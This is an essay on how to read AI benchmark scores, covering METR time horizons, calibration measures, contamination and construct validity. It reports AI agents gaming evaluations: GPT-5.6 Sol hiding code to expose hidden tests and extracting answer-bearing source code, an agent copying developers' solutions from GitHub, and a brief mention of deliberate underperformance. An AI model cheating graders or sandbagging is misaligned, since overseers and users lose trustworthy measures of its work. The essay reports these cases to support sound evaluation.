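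The horizon measures how long the work takes a human, not how long an AI can run unattended. In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a METR researcher gives examples of the tasks. Picking out which of a few files probably contains a password takes a person seconds, and writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled takes about eight hours.

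A curve of this kind can produce a score of 50% on a benchmark with tasks of very different lengths. Suppose that a system has a horizon of one hour and β = 1, and that the 200 tasks consist of 40 at each of five lengths:

| Human time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 15 hours | 6% |

The average is 50%, but a user whose jobs take 15 minutes could expect 80% if those jobs resemble the test tasks.

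A system with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks could still be like A, B or C. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, are close to system C. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of the tasks it always passed or always failed may be less certain than they look, though, since a system that passes a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing it eight times in a row.

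### Where the time horizon becomes unreliable

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which may be useful to people who need fewer failures. It equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), which follows from the formula for P. If a system's 50% horizon is two hours, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes when β = 1 and 12 minutes when β = 0.6.

METR calculates the 80% horizon from one two-parameter curve fitted to all of the results, so performance on very long tasks can change the estimate for short ones. METR's Thomas Kwa explains that a model can get better at the tasks it passes 20% of the time and end up with a lower 80% horizon.

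Better results on easy tasks can also lower the 50% horizon. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve too shallow. METR also found that the curves predicted results on unseen tasks best when every model had the same slope. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about the individual model.

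Kwa says nobody can estimate a 99% horizon from the present tasks. An estimate would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Long horizons are uncertain for a different reason. METR's suite had about 230 tasks, and none took longer than 30 hours. For most of the longer tasks, human times were estimated rather than measured. When a model passes most of the long tasks, few results remain to show where its success rate drops below 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore added a notice in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

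That limit applies to the older suite. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

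Even below 16 hours, a single model's horizon is a rough figure. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. That interval treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the intervals widen by 14% once they allow for uncertainty in those times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are much better evidence for claims about the trend than for a decision about one model.

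The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the systems hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose steadily with human time. Raising a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

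### Breaking a score down by type of task

A user who has the result for each task can divide the tasks into groups and calculate a score for each group. These scores are useful only if the user can tell which group a new task belongs to before handing it over. For example, a user can see that an invoice is in a foreign language, but nobody can tell in advance which tasks will need an unusual idea.

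Testers should group tasks by a visible feature they share, not by their results. If system B passed 100 tasks and a tester labeled them its strengths, B would pass only about 50 of them on a second run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by repeated runs into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. This is a good start, but the tester still has to find that feature for each group.

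*DMAIC-Bench*, a test of multi-stage analysis, shows how much an agent's consistency can vary with the type of task. It sorts its tasks into tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop", and most agents attempted each task three times. If GPT-6 Astra got a "stop" task right once, it got it right all three times. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" than on "stop", while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop". On "divert", 11 of the 13 agents got no task right all three times, and the best agent did so on only 11% of the tasks. The agents kept failing the same tasks, so more attempts would have helped little.

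Differences between fields can be even larger. METR found that horizons on maths tasks were similar to those on software tasks, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that the models kept improving quickly at tasks a program can check, but were weaker at tasks requiring judgement.

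Breaking down a score can mislead because small groups vary a lot by chance. Suppose that the 200 tasks come in ten types of 20, and that the system's true success rate is 50% on every type. Each type's score has a margin of error of ±22 points. The best type would typically score about 67% and the worst about 33%. There is a 71% chance that at least one type scores at least 70% or at most 30%. A user who looked only at the best and worst types would mistake this chance variation for a real strength and a real weakness.

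About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public, and leaving them out cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. For most models the change was 5–10%. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from a few machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had passed four of them 0–50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed them 86–100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

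A user can guard against this by moving each group's score part of the way towards the overall average. The share of the difference to keep is

w = D / (D + E)

where D is the variance of the true success rates between types and E is the variance due to chance within a type. Suppose that the true rates typically differ from the average by ten percentage points. For types with 20 tasks, D is then 0.010, E is 0.0125 and w is 0.44. A type that scored 70% would get an estimate of 59%. With 200 tasks per type, w would be 0.89 and the estimate 68%. Mixed models like NIST's can do this automatically and estimate D from the data.

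Once the groups are large enough, a user can weight the groups' scores to match their own work. For example, suppose 70% of a user's jobs take 15 minutes and 30% take an hour. If the system with the one-hour horizon scored exactly as in the table, its expected success rate on those jobs is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71%. This estimate uses only 80 of the 200 tasks, so its margin is ±10 points, compared with ±7 for the overall score. The system will probably do better on this user's work than the headline 50%, but the margin is too wide to show whether it reaches a required rate of 67%.

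## Whether failures can be foreseen

Users often can't tell from a task's visible features whether the system will fail at it, but the system itself, or a separate tool, may still flag an answer as probably wrong.

Suppose the system that passed 100 of 200 tasks labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". Its labels are good but not perfect, unlike those of the invented system with a warning light described earlier, which matched the results exactly. It labels 90 answers "sure", and 86 of them (96%) are right. It labels the other 110 "unsure", and 14 of them (13%) are right. The score is still 50%, but a user who accepts only the "sure" answers gets answers to 45% of the tasks, and 96% of those answers are right.

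Knowing which outputs the system is sure of can make a useless system worth using. The person who takes an hour to do a task and 40 minutes to check one would average 70 minutes per task by checking everything, ten more than without the system. If they check only the sure outputs and do the other tasks themselves, the checked tasks take about 43 minutes on average and the others take 60, so the overall average is 52 minutes. The system then saves them eight minutes per task.

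The labels don't make the system good enough for every use. For the invoices described earlier, filing only the 90 sure ones would lose £220, because 96% is still below the required 98%. Filing all 200 would lose £9,600. The 96% is an estimate from only 90 tasks, with a 95% Wilson interval of 89% to 98%.

Another system might get 100 of 200 tasks right but report 50% confidence on every one. Its confidence is perfectly accurate, since half of its answers are right, but it doesn't help the user choose which answers to accept.

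### Measuring a warning

A system that always reports 50% confidence and is right half the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A user who wants to choose which answers to trust depends mainly on discrimination.

To calculate the usual measures for the sure/unsure system, suppose that "sure" means a stated confidence of 90% and "unsure" means 20%.

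**Calibration error** is the average gap between a system's stated confidence and its success rate. Testers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The system gets 86 of its 90 sure answers right, but at 90% confidence it should get 81. It gets 14 of its 110 unsure answers right, but at 20% confidence it should get 22. The gaps are 5 and 8 answers out of 200, so the calibration error is 13/200, or 0.065. The system that always reports 50% has a calibration error of zero.

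A low calibration error doesn't mean that a system is useful, or even that it is ever right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model would have no calibration error if it answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time. A model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error.

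**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The system is sure on 86 of the 100 successes and unsure on 96 of the 100 failures. The success has the higher confidence in 0.86 × 0.96 = 83% of pairs, and the two tie in another 17%, so the AUROC is 0.83 + 0.17/2, or about 0.91. A system gets 0.5 if it reports the same confidence every time and 1 if every success has a higher confidence than every failure.

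AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If "sure" meant 99% and "unsure" meant 98%, the AUROC would still be 0.91, although the stated numbers would be badly misleading. A user who has some marked results can correct poor calibration by replacing each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that confidence, here 96% and 13%. This relabelling can't fix poor discrimination, because it can't separate right and wrong answers that share a confidence.

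**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. For the sure/unsure system it is

(86 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9² + 14 × 0.8² + 96 × 0.2²) / 200 = 0.0845

The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the stated confidences separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A system that always reports 50% scores 0.25. If the stated confidences were 96% and 13%, the score would be 0.080, so poor calibration accounts for only about 0.004 of the 0.0845.

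Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) warn in *PredictaBoard* that Brier scores can mislead when two systems have different accuracies. A system that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which is better than the sure/unsure system's score, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

**The curve of error against coverage** shows the error rate among the answers a user accepts, starting with the most confident. Coverage is the share of answers the user accepts. At 45% coverage, the sure/unsure system's error rate is 4/90, or about 4%. If the user also accepts half of the unsure answers, chosen at random, coverage rises to 72.5% and the error rate to about 36%. At full coverage, the error rate is 50%. The system that always reports 50% has an expected error rate of 50% at every coverage.

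| Measure | Sure/unsure system | Always reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.065 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.0845 | 0.25 |
| Error rate at 45% coverage | 4% | 50% |

The curve is the most direct of these measures for deciding whether to rely on a system. Users choose the highest error rate they can tolerate and read off how much of the work the system can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate this with two invented systems, one right 66% of the time and the other 50%. The weaker system has the better predictor of success, so it can do more of the work within a given error tolerance.

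### Scores that penalise wrong answers

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives a system no credit for answering "I don't know." A guess has some chance of being right, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They argue that developers who select models by such scores end up rewarding confident falsehoods.

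Their remedy builds on an old idea from examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With these values, the earlier formula for unchecked output gives a required success rate of t, so answering earns points on average only when the system's chance of being right is above t.

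At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) For the system in the running example, with t = 0.75:

- Answering all 200 tasks earns 100 − 3 × 100 = −200 points.
- Answering only the 90 sure tasks earns 86 − 3 × 4 = +74 points.

Accuracy would rank these the other way round, since the second approach gets 86 of 200 right instead of 100.

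The same reversal occurs with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but when GPT-5-mini gave an answer, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1 point, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

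GPT-5's accuracy on the same questions was 49%, close to that of the running example. Kalai and colleagues had it answer each question twice, judge whether the two answers were consistent, and decline to answer if they weren't. Accuracy fell to 42%, but the published scores imply that the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from about 44% to 14%. The system now answered 56% of the questions and got about three-quarters of those right. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the check made the system worse.

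Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can decline more often when errors carry a larger penalty. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models mostly declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

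The paper acknowledges that real users rarely say how confident they want a system to be. A model's score under a stated penalty for wrong answers may therefore overstate how well it will avoid answering when unsure in ordinary use. This is less of a concern for a buyer who can put the penalty in the system's standing instructions.

### The system's own forecasts

A system that states its confidence after answering helps the user decide whether to accept the answer. A forecast made before the attempt could also avoid wasted work, which may be substantial for an agent that works for hours. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments that tested such forecasts on programming tasks.

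In one experiment, researchers asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task while preparing its forecast. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. The Claude models' forecasts improved with general capability, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

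Another experiment used tasks that each model had a 50% chance of solving. The researchers offered the model a series of nine work contracts, each paying $1 for a success and costing $1 for a failure. Taking every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew in advance which tasks it would solve would earn $0.50 per contract offered. A system with the sure and unsure labels described above would earn $0.41 by taking only the 45% of contracts on which it was sure.

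The models saw the results of the contracts they had accepted, but all of them still forecast success rates above 50%. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and earned about nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts. They had become only slightly better at telling good contracts from bad ones. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the losses came from forecasts that were too high.

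In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, after each tool call, estimated again how likely they were to succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, then rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail after the work than at the start, and models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

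These experiments give a user some reason to use a system's forecasts to rank tasks, but little reason to take the percentages literally. They tested forecasts only on programming tasks. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

### Predictors outside and inside the model

A user can train a separate program on the system's past successes and failures, rather than ask the system itself whether it will succeed. The program learns which questions the system tends to get wrong and estimates the chance of success on a new one. Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard to test such programs, which must make their estimates without seeing the system's answer.

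One study used results from 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. For each model, it trained 12 simple predictors of the model's failures, using numerical representations of each question's text, and tested them on questions not used in training. Most predictors performed close to chance, and only a few were noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7.

An AUROC of 0.7 can be too low to help. Suppose a system gets 100 of 200 tasks right, and a predictor marks 70 of the successes and 30 of the failures as safe. The predictor's AUROC is 0.70, but only 70% of the answers it marks as safe are right. At t = 0.75, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, accepting those answers scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20 points, which is worse than the 0 points from not using the system.

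In PredictaBoard, the best pairs of model and predictor could cover a good share of the questions with error rates below 20%, a modest result given that the best model was already right 75% of the time. The share dropped sharply when the limit was 10%, and it was close to zero for every pair at limits below 5%. It was also lower when predictors trained on MMLU-Pro were tested on BIG-Bench Hard, the reasoning collection. The pairs that did best on familiar questions were not the best on unfamiliar ones, so a user can't choose a predictor for unfamiliar questions by its results on familiar ones.

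A predictor can become less trustworthy on new work even if it separates successes from failures equally well. The "sure" label in the running example covers 86% of successes and 4% of failures. If the new work is harder and the system succeeds on only 20% of it, about 20% of its answers will be labeled sure (0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.04). Only 84% of those will be right, compared with 96% on the test, because there are now four failures for every success. The AUROC is still 0.91 despite this drop.

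PredictaBoard covers models only up to GPT-4o, and its predictors were baselines that the researchers hoped others would beat. Using information from inside the model may improve predictions. As a language model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to past successes and failures, and converts it into a probability of success before the model writes anything.

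In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes for several open models on maths and programming problems. The probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, had an average AUROC of 0.80 over three maths tests when the model took a majority vote over five answers. A predictor that used only the words in the question got 0.72. On programming problems, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, depending on the model.

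Simple predictors sometimes did as well as probes. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model that solved 52.5% of the maths problems with one attempt at each, the probe had an AUROC of 0.68, while question length alone had 0.73. These averages are noisy because one of the three tests has only 30 problems. Still, anyone considering a probe should first check how well question length predicts failures.

The probes also got worse as the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, switching from low to high reasoning raised accuracy on the maths tests from 86.6% to 92.0%, but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network raised the AUROC back to 0.76, so some of the information was still present in a form that a linear probe couldn't extract. This result is more relevant to current models than the higher figures for models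 that answer directly, because current models often reason at length first.

Probes of a model's activations predicted how hard people find a problem better than they predicted whether the model would fail it. On competition problems that many students had attempted, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A user who takes long reasoning as a sign of trouble may therefore reject good answers.

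Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on programming, so its value on an unfamiliar kind of task is unknown. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't give to customers of their closed models. With access, even an imperfect probe can save money. The researchers sent each problem to whichever model had the best balance of predicted success and cost, and matched the accuracy of their strongest model on one maths test at about 70% lower cost.

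### Task demands and ability profiles

Predictors trained on question text or activations can learn patterns that hold only for their training tasks. ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in 2026, instead rates the demands of each task on 18 scales and the abilities of each model on the same scales. It then compares the two to predict whether the model will succeed. Its developers applied it to 63 tasks and 15 language models.

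Suppose a model can handle very specialised knowledge but only simple planning. It could answer a question about a rare disease but not arrange a week of appointments with many constraints. If a general test gave both kinds of task equal weight, the model might score 50% on average, and its ability profile would show which half it could do.

This approach can be useful for unfamiliar work, since a new kind of task may still make familiar demands. But it depends on the scales capturing whatever makes the new task hard. If a system fails on a firm's invoices because of an odd file format, and no scale covers file formats, the prediction will be too optimistic. A profile also describes only one model, so applying the method to a newer model requires that model's own test results.

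### How people extrapolate

Most users have no predictor of when a system will fail. They try it on a few tasks and infer from the results what else it can do. This often works with a human colleague.

According to a review by Pacchiardi and colleagues, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) found that people overestimate a language model's future performance on the basis of earlier interactions, especially with larger models when the stakes are high. The review also describes a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting what GPT-4 would get right. Both results concern models that are now old. People may have learned to predict failures better since then, but newer models may also fail in less familiar ways.

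In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) later tested whether such an inference would be sound even if people made it carefully. They took 31 tables of data from fields such as medicine, finance and transport, and asked four models to predict one column from the others without any training examples. Repeating this with different columns gave 316 prediction tasks. In many tables, a model predicted some columns very well and did worse than chance on others.

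For GPT-4o-mini, 19% of the variation in performance was between tables and 81% was between columns of the same table. Seeing the model do well on some columns of a medical table would therefore have told a user little about how it would do on another column. Part of the reason is that some columns are hard for anyone to predict. When the researchers divided each result by that of a conventional program trained on the answers, differences between tables accounted for 53% of the variation. The models were better at some subjects than others, but a user who needs a certain success rate can't ignore the tasks that are hard for everyone.

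Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also unreliable. Their predictions were more informative, even before anyone knew the right answers. For instance, a model that gives nearly the same probability for every row is probably not distinguishing between the rows.

Confidence in individual predictions was often useful too, though the percentages were badly calibrated. Its AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 across tasks and tended to be higher on tasks the model was good at. A system's confidence may therefore be least informative on the work where users most need a warning. The newest of the four models was GPT-4o, so this pattern may not hold for current models.

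A user can find out fairly easily whether a warning works on their own tasks by checking some of the answers the system marks as sure. If four of the first 20 are wrong, the 96% from the test almost certainly doesn't apply, because a system that was right 96% of the time would get four or more wrong in only about one in 100 such samples.

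## Whether the result carries over from the test to the use

A score comes from test tasks, but the user has other work to do. To get from "the system passed 100 of 200 tasks" to "the system will succeed on half of my work", a user has to accept four claims:

1. The grader marked the answers correctly.
2. The system earned its passes by doing the tasks, without having seen the answers or tricked the grader.
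3. The tasks represent the ability that the test is supposed to measure.
4. That ability is what the user's work requires.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A medical exam may have a correct answer key, honest answers and a fair selection of questions from all of medicine, but a clinic that wants the system to reply to patients would still need to know whether it notices what a patient has left out. Flawed answer keys undermine the first claim and, as shown earlier, lower the test's ceiling.

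Psychologists faced the same problem with tests for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and developed the idea of construct validity in response, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measuring what Matters*. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that when there is no outside measure to compare a test against, testers can ask whether its results fit a wider theory of the trait. Samuel Messick later extended validity to the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take because of it. He pointed out that a test can leave out part of the trait, or its scores can depend on something other than the trait. Michael Kane then treated validation as an argument, in which testers write down every inference between a performance and a decision and examine the doubtful ones. Under this approach, a test can be valid for one use but not for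 another. The four claims above follow Kane's approach.

### Passes the system didn't earn

A model may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training, which researchers call contamination. Bean and colleagues consider this likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower process with a similar effect, in which developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular test, and over time those techniques come to suit that test in particular.

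If a system already knows a share x of the answers and succeeds on a share k of the other tasks, its score is

s = x + (1 − x)k

This is the formula for guessing, with x in place of the floor. If the system with a score of 50% knew a fifth of the answers in advance, k would be 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, which is the success rate a user could expect on new tasks of the same kind.

Testers can look for contamination by writing new questions and comparing scores on the old and new ones. Bean and colleagues report that when researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, models scored significantly lower on the new questions. Such comparisons need a lot of questions. With 200 old and 200 new questions, testers would detect a drop from 50% to 37.5% only about seven times in ten.

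An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. METR (2025) gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks that open-source software developers had already completed. In several runs, the agent found the developer's own solution on GitHub, the website that hosts the projects. METR discovered this by reading the runs, and left those runs out of the results.

Agents can also exploit the grader. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found so much cheating that it could not settle on a time horizon. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it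 had tested with the same harness.

The table shows METR's three estimates of the 50% time horizon. The last column applies the same choices to the system that passed 100 of 200 tasks, supposing it cheated on 20 of those 100.

| How testers count cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | 95% interval | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 80/200 = 40% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 80/180 = 44% |
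| As success | over 270 hours | not given | 100/200 = 50% |

The choice changes the example score by 10 points but multiplies the horizon by more than 20. An estimate of a long horizon depends on a few very long tasks, and when METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative ones.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

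If a user's work has no hidden tests, a model's ability to exploit them is no help, so counting cheating as success overstates how well the model will do for that user. Counting cheating as failure may understate it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. In the example, the honest success rate lies between 40% and 50%, provided the testers caught every instance of cheating. They could narrow the range by closing the loopholes and running the 20 tasks again. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the model may cheat more or less often in use than it did in the test.

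### Abilities the test didn't bring out

A score can also be too low because the testers gave the system poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. This happened in several cases described earlier, including the DeepSeek model that scored much lower with one set of tools than with another. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability, which is a matter of conduct.

To reduce such errors, METR first runs each new model on a small set of practice tasks. Its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. After the full test, they check whether the model was allowed enough tokens, the units of text that models read and write. A buyer can ask whether the testers behind a published score took similar steps.

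A score can also depend on whether the system puts its answers in the required format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured output, such as JSON, a notation for data that other programs can read. If a system breaks the format on one in ten of the tasks it has otherwise solved, a score of 50% means that it solved about 56%. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries. But if the user's software also requires JSON and doesn't retry, 50% is the more relevant figure.

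The same reasoning applies to the effort testers put into prompts and tools. Finding out the most a system can do takes a test with the best available setup, but someone deciding whether to rely on it needs a test with a setup like their own. A score from weeks of tuning would overstate how well the system would work for an office that plans to type one-line requests.

### Whether the tasks represent the ability

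Benchmarks often have broad names, such as "reasoning", but contain much narrower tasks. Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark builders justify using those tasks to measure the broader ability. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, reduced these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

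The experts found weaknesses in nearly every paper:

- About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Of the definitions in the other papers, 47.8% were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only artificial ones.
- Only 17.1% drew any of their tasks at random from a defined range, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available.
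- Just 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

The choice of tasks in a benchmark can change what its score means. Some maths benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American competition that bans calculators, so the numbers are easy to handle by hand. A model's score on these questions doesn't predict how well it will handle the large, awkward numbers in accounts that a user needs to reconcile.

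The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies publish themselves. When two experts each read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate. Small errors in them would not change the overall conclusion.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for builders, which a reader can also use to question an existing benchmark:

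- **Definition:** say exactly what the benchmark measures, and score its parts separately.
- **Isolation:** control for other skills that affect the score, such as following a format.
- **Representative tasks:** sample from the whole range of possible tasks and check their quality.
- **Reused data:** describe the limits of any older dataset or exam.
- **Contamination:** test for it, and keep some tasks private.
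- **Statistics:** report the sample size and the uncertainty.
- **Error analysis:** find out whether failures come from the ability in question or from something else.
- **Justification:** explain why the tasks and the scoring matter for a real application.

One assessment of the GSM8K benchmark found it generally valid for school maths problems, but was more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension. The narrower claim about school maths is well supported, and a user who needs help with school maths can rely on it without settling what "reasoning" means.

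### Passing the test and doing acceptable work

Even when a test represents an ability well, the user's work may demand more. Let a be the share of passes that a user would accept as finished work, and b the share of failures they would accept anyway. The success rate in use is

u = s × a + (1 − s) × b

A user can compare u with the required success rate. Published studies give some idea of a and b for software, where tests check whether a program works but its maintainers also care about how it is written.

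In its experiment with 18 tasks, METR ran the human developers' tests on the agent's code and then reviewed a sample by hand. The tasks had taken the developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of ±19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so this is weak evidence about how often code that passes is acceptable. If half of all passing attempts were acceptable, all four would still be unacceptable one time in 16.

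The reasons for rejection are more informative than the count. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. They were still useful, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring each up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took. Both projects were also large and had strict standards, and METR had put little effort into tuning the agent.

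METR (2026) followed this up in March with the study of software maintainers mentioned earlier. Maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 reported problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The fixes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most had already passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 original human fixes they reviewed, although the projects had adopted all of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

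For a system scoring 50%, a = 0.5 and b = 0 give a success rate of 25%. METR checked whether b is zero by showing maintainers some fixes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected work on one of 27 problems. Setting b to 0.04 raises the success rate only to 27%. Without the adjustment for human fixes, acceptance was about a third to a half of the benchmark score, or 17% to 25% in this example. The adjusted figure is better for comparing the system with a human programmer, while the unadjusted one is closer to the acceptance rate someone would see if they submitted the fixes to these maintainers.

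Many of the rejections were for style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which wouldn't matter to someone who needs a program to run once. Others were for fixes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which would be a problem for nearly everyone. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. It expects better prompts to remove many of the faults. METR found some sign that benchmark scores were rising faster than acceptance, but this disappeared when it looked only at the models that were the best of their time.

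The gap between test and use can be much wider when success is hard to define in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further credits for running experiments. The human researchers then reviewed the agents' results as if for the conference.

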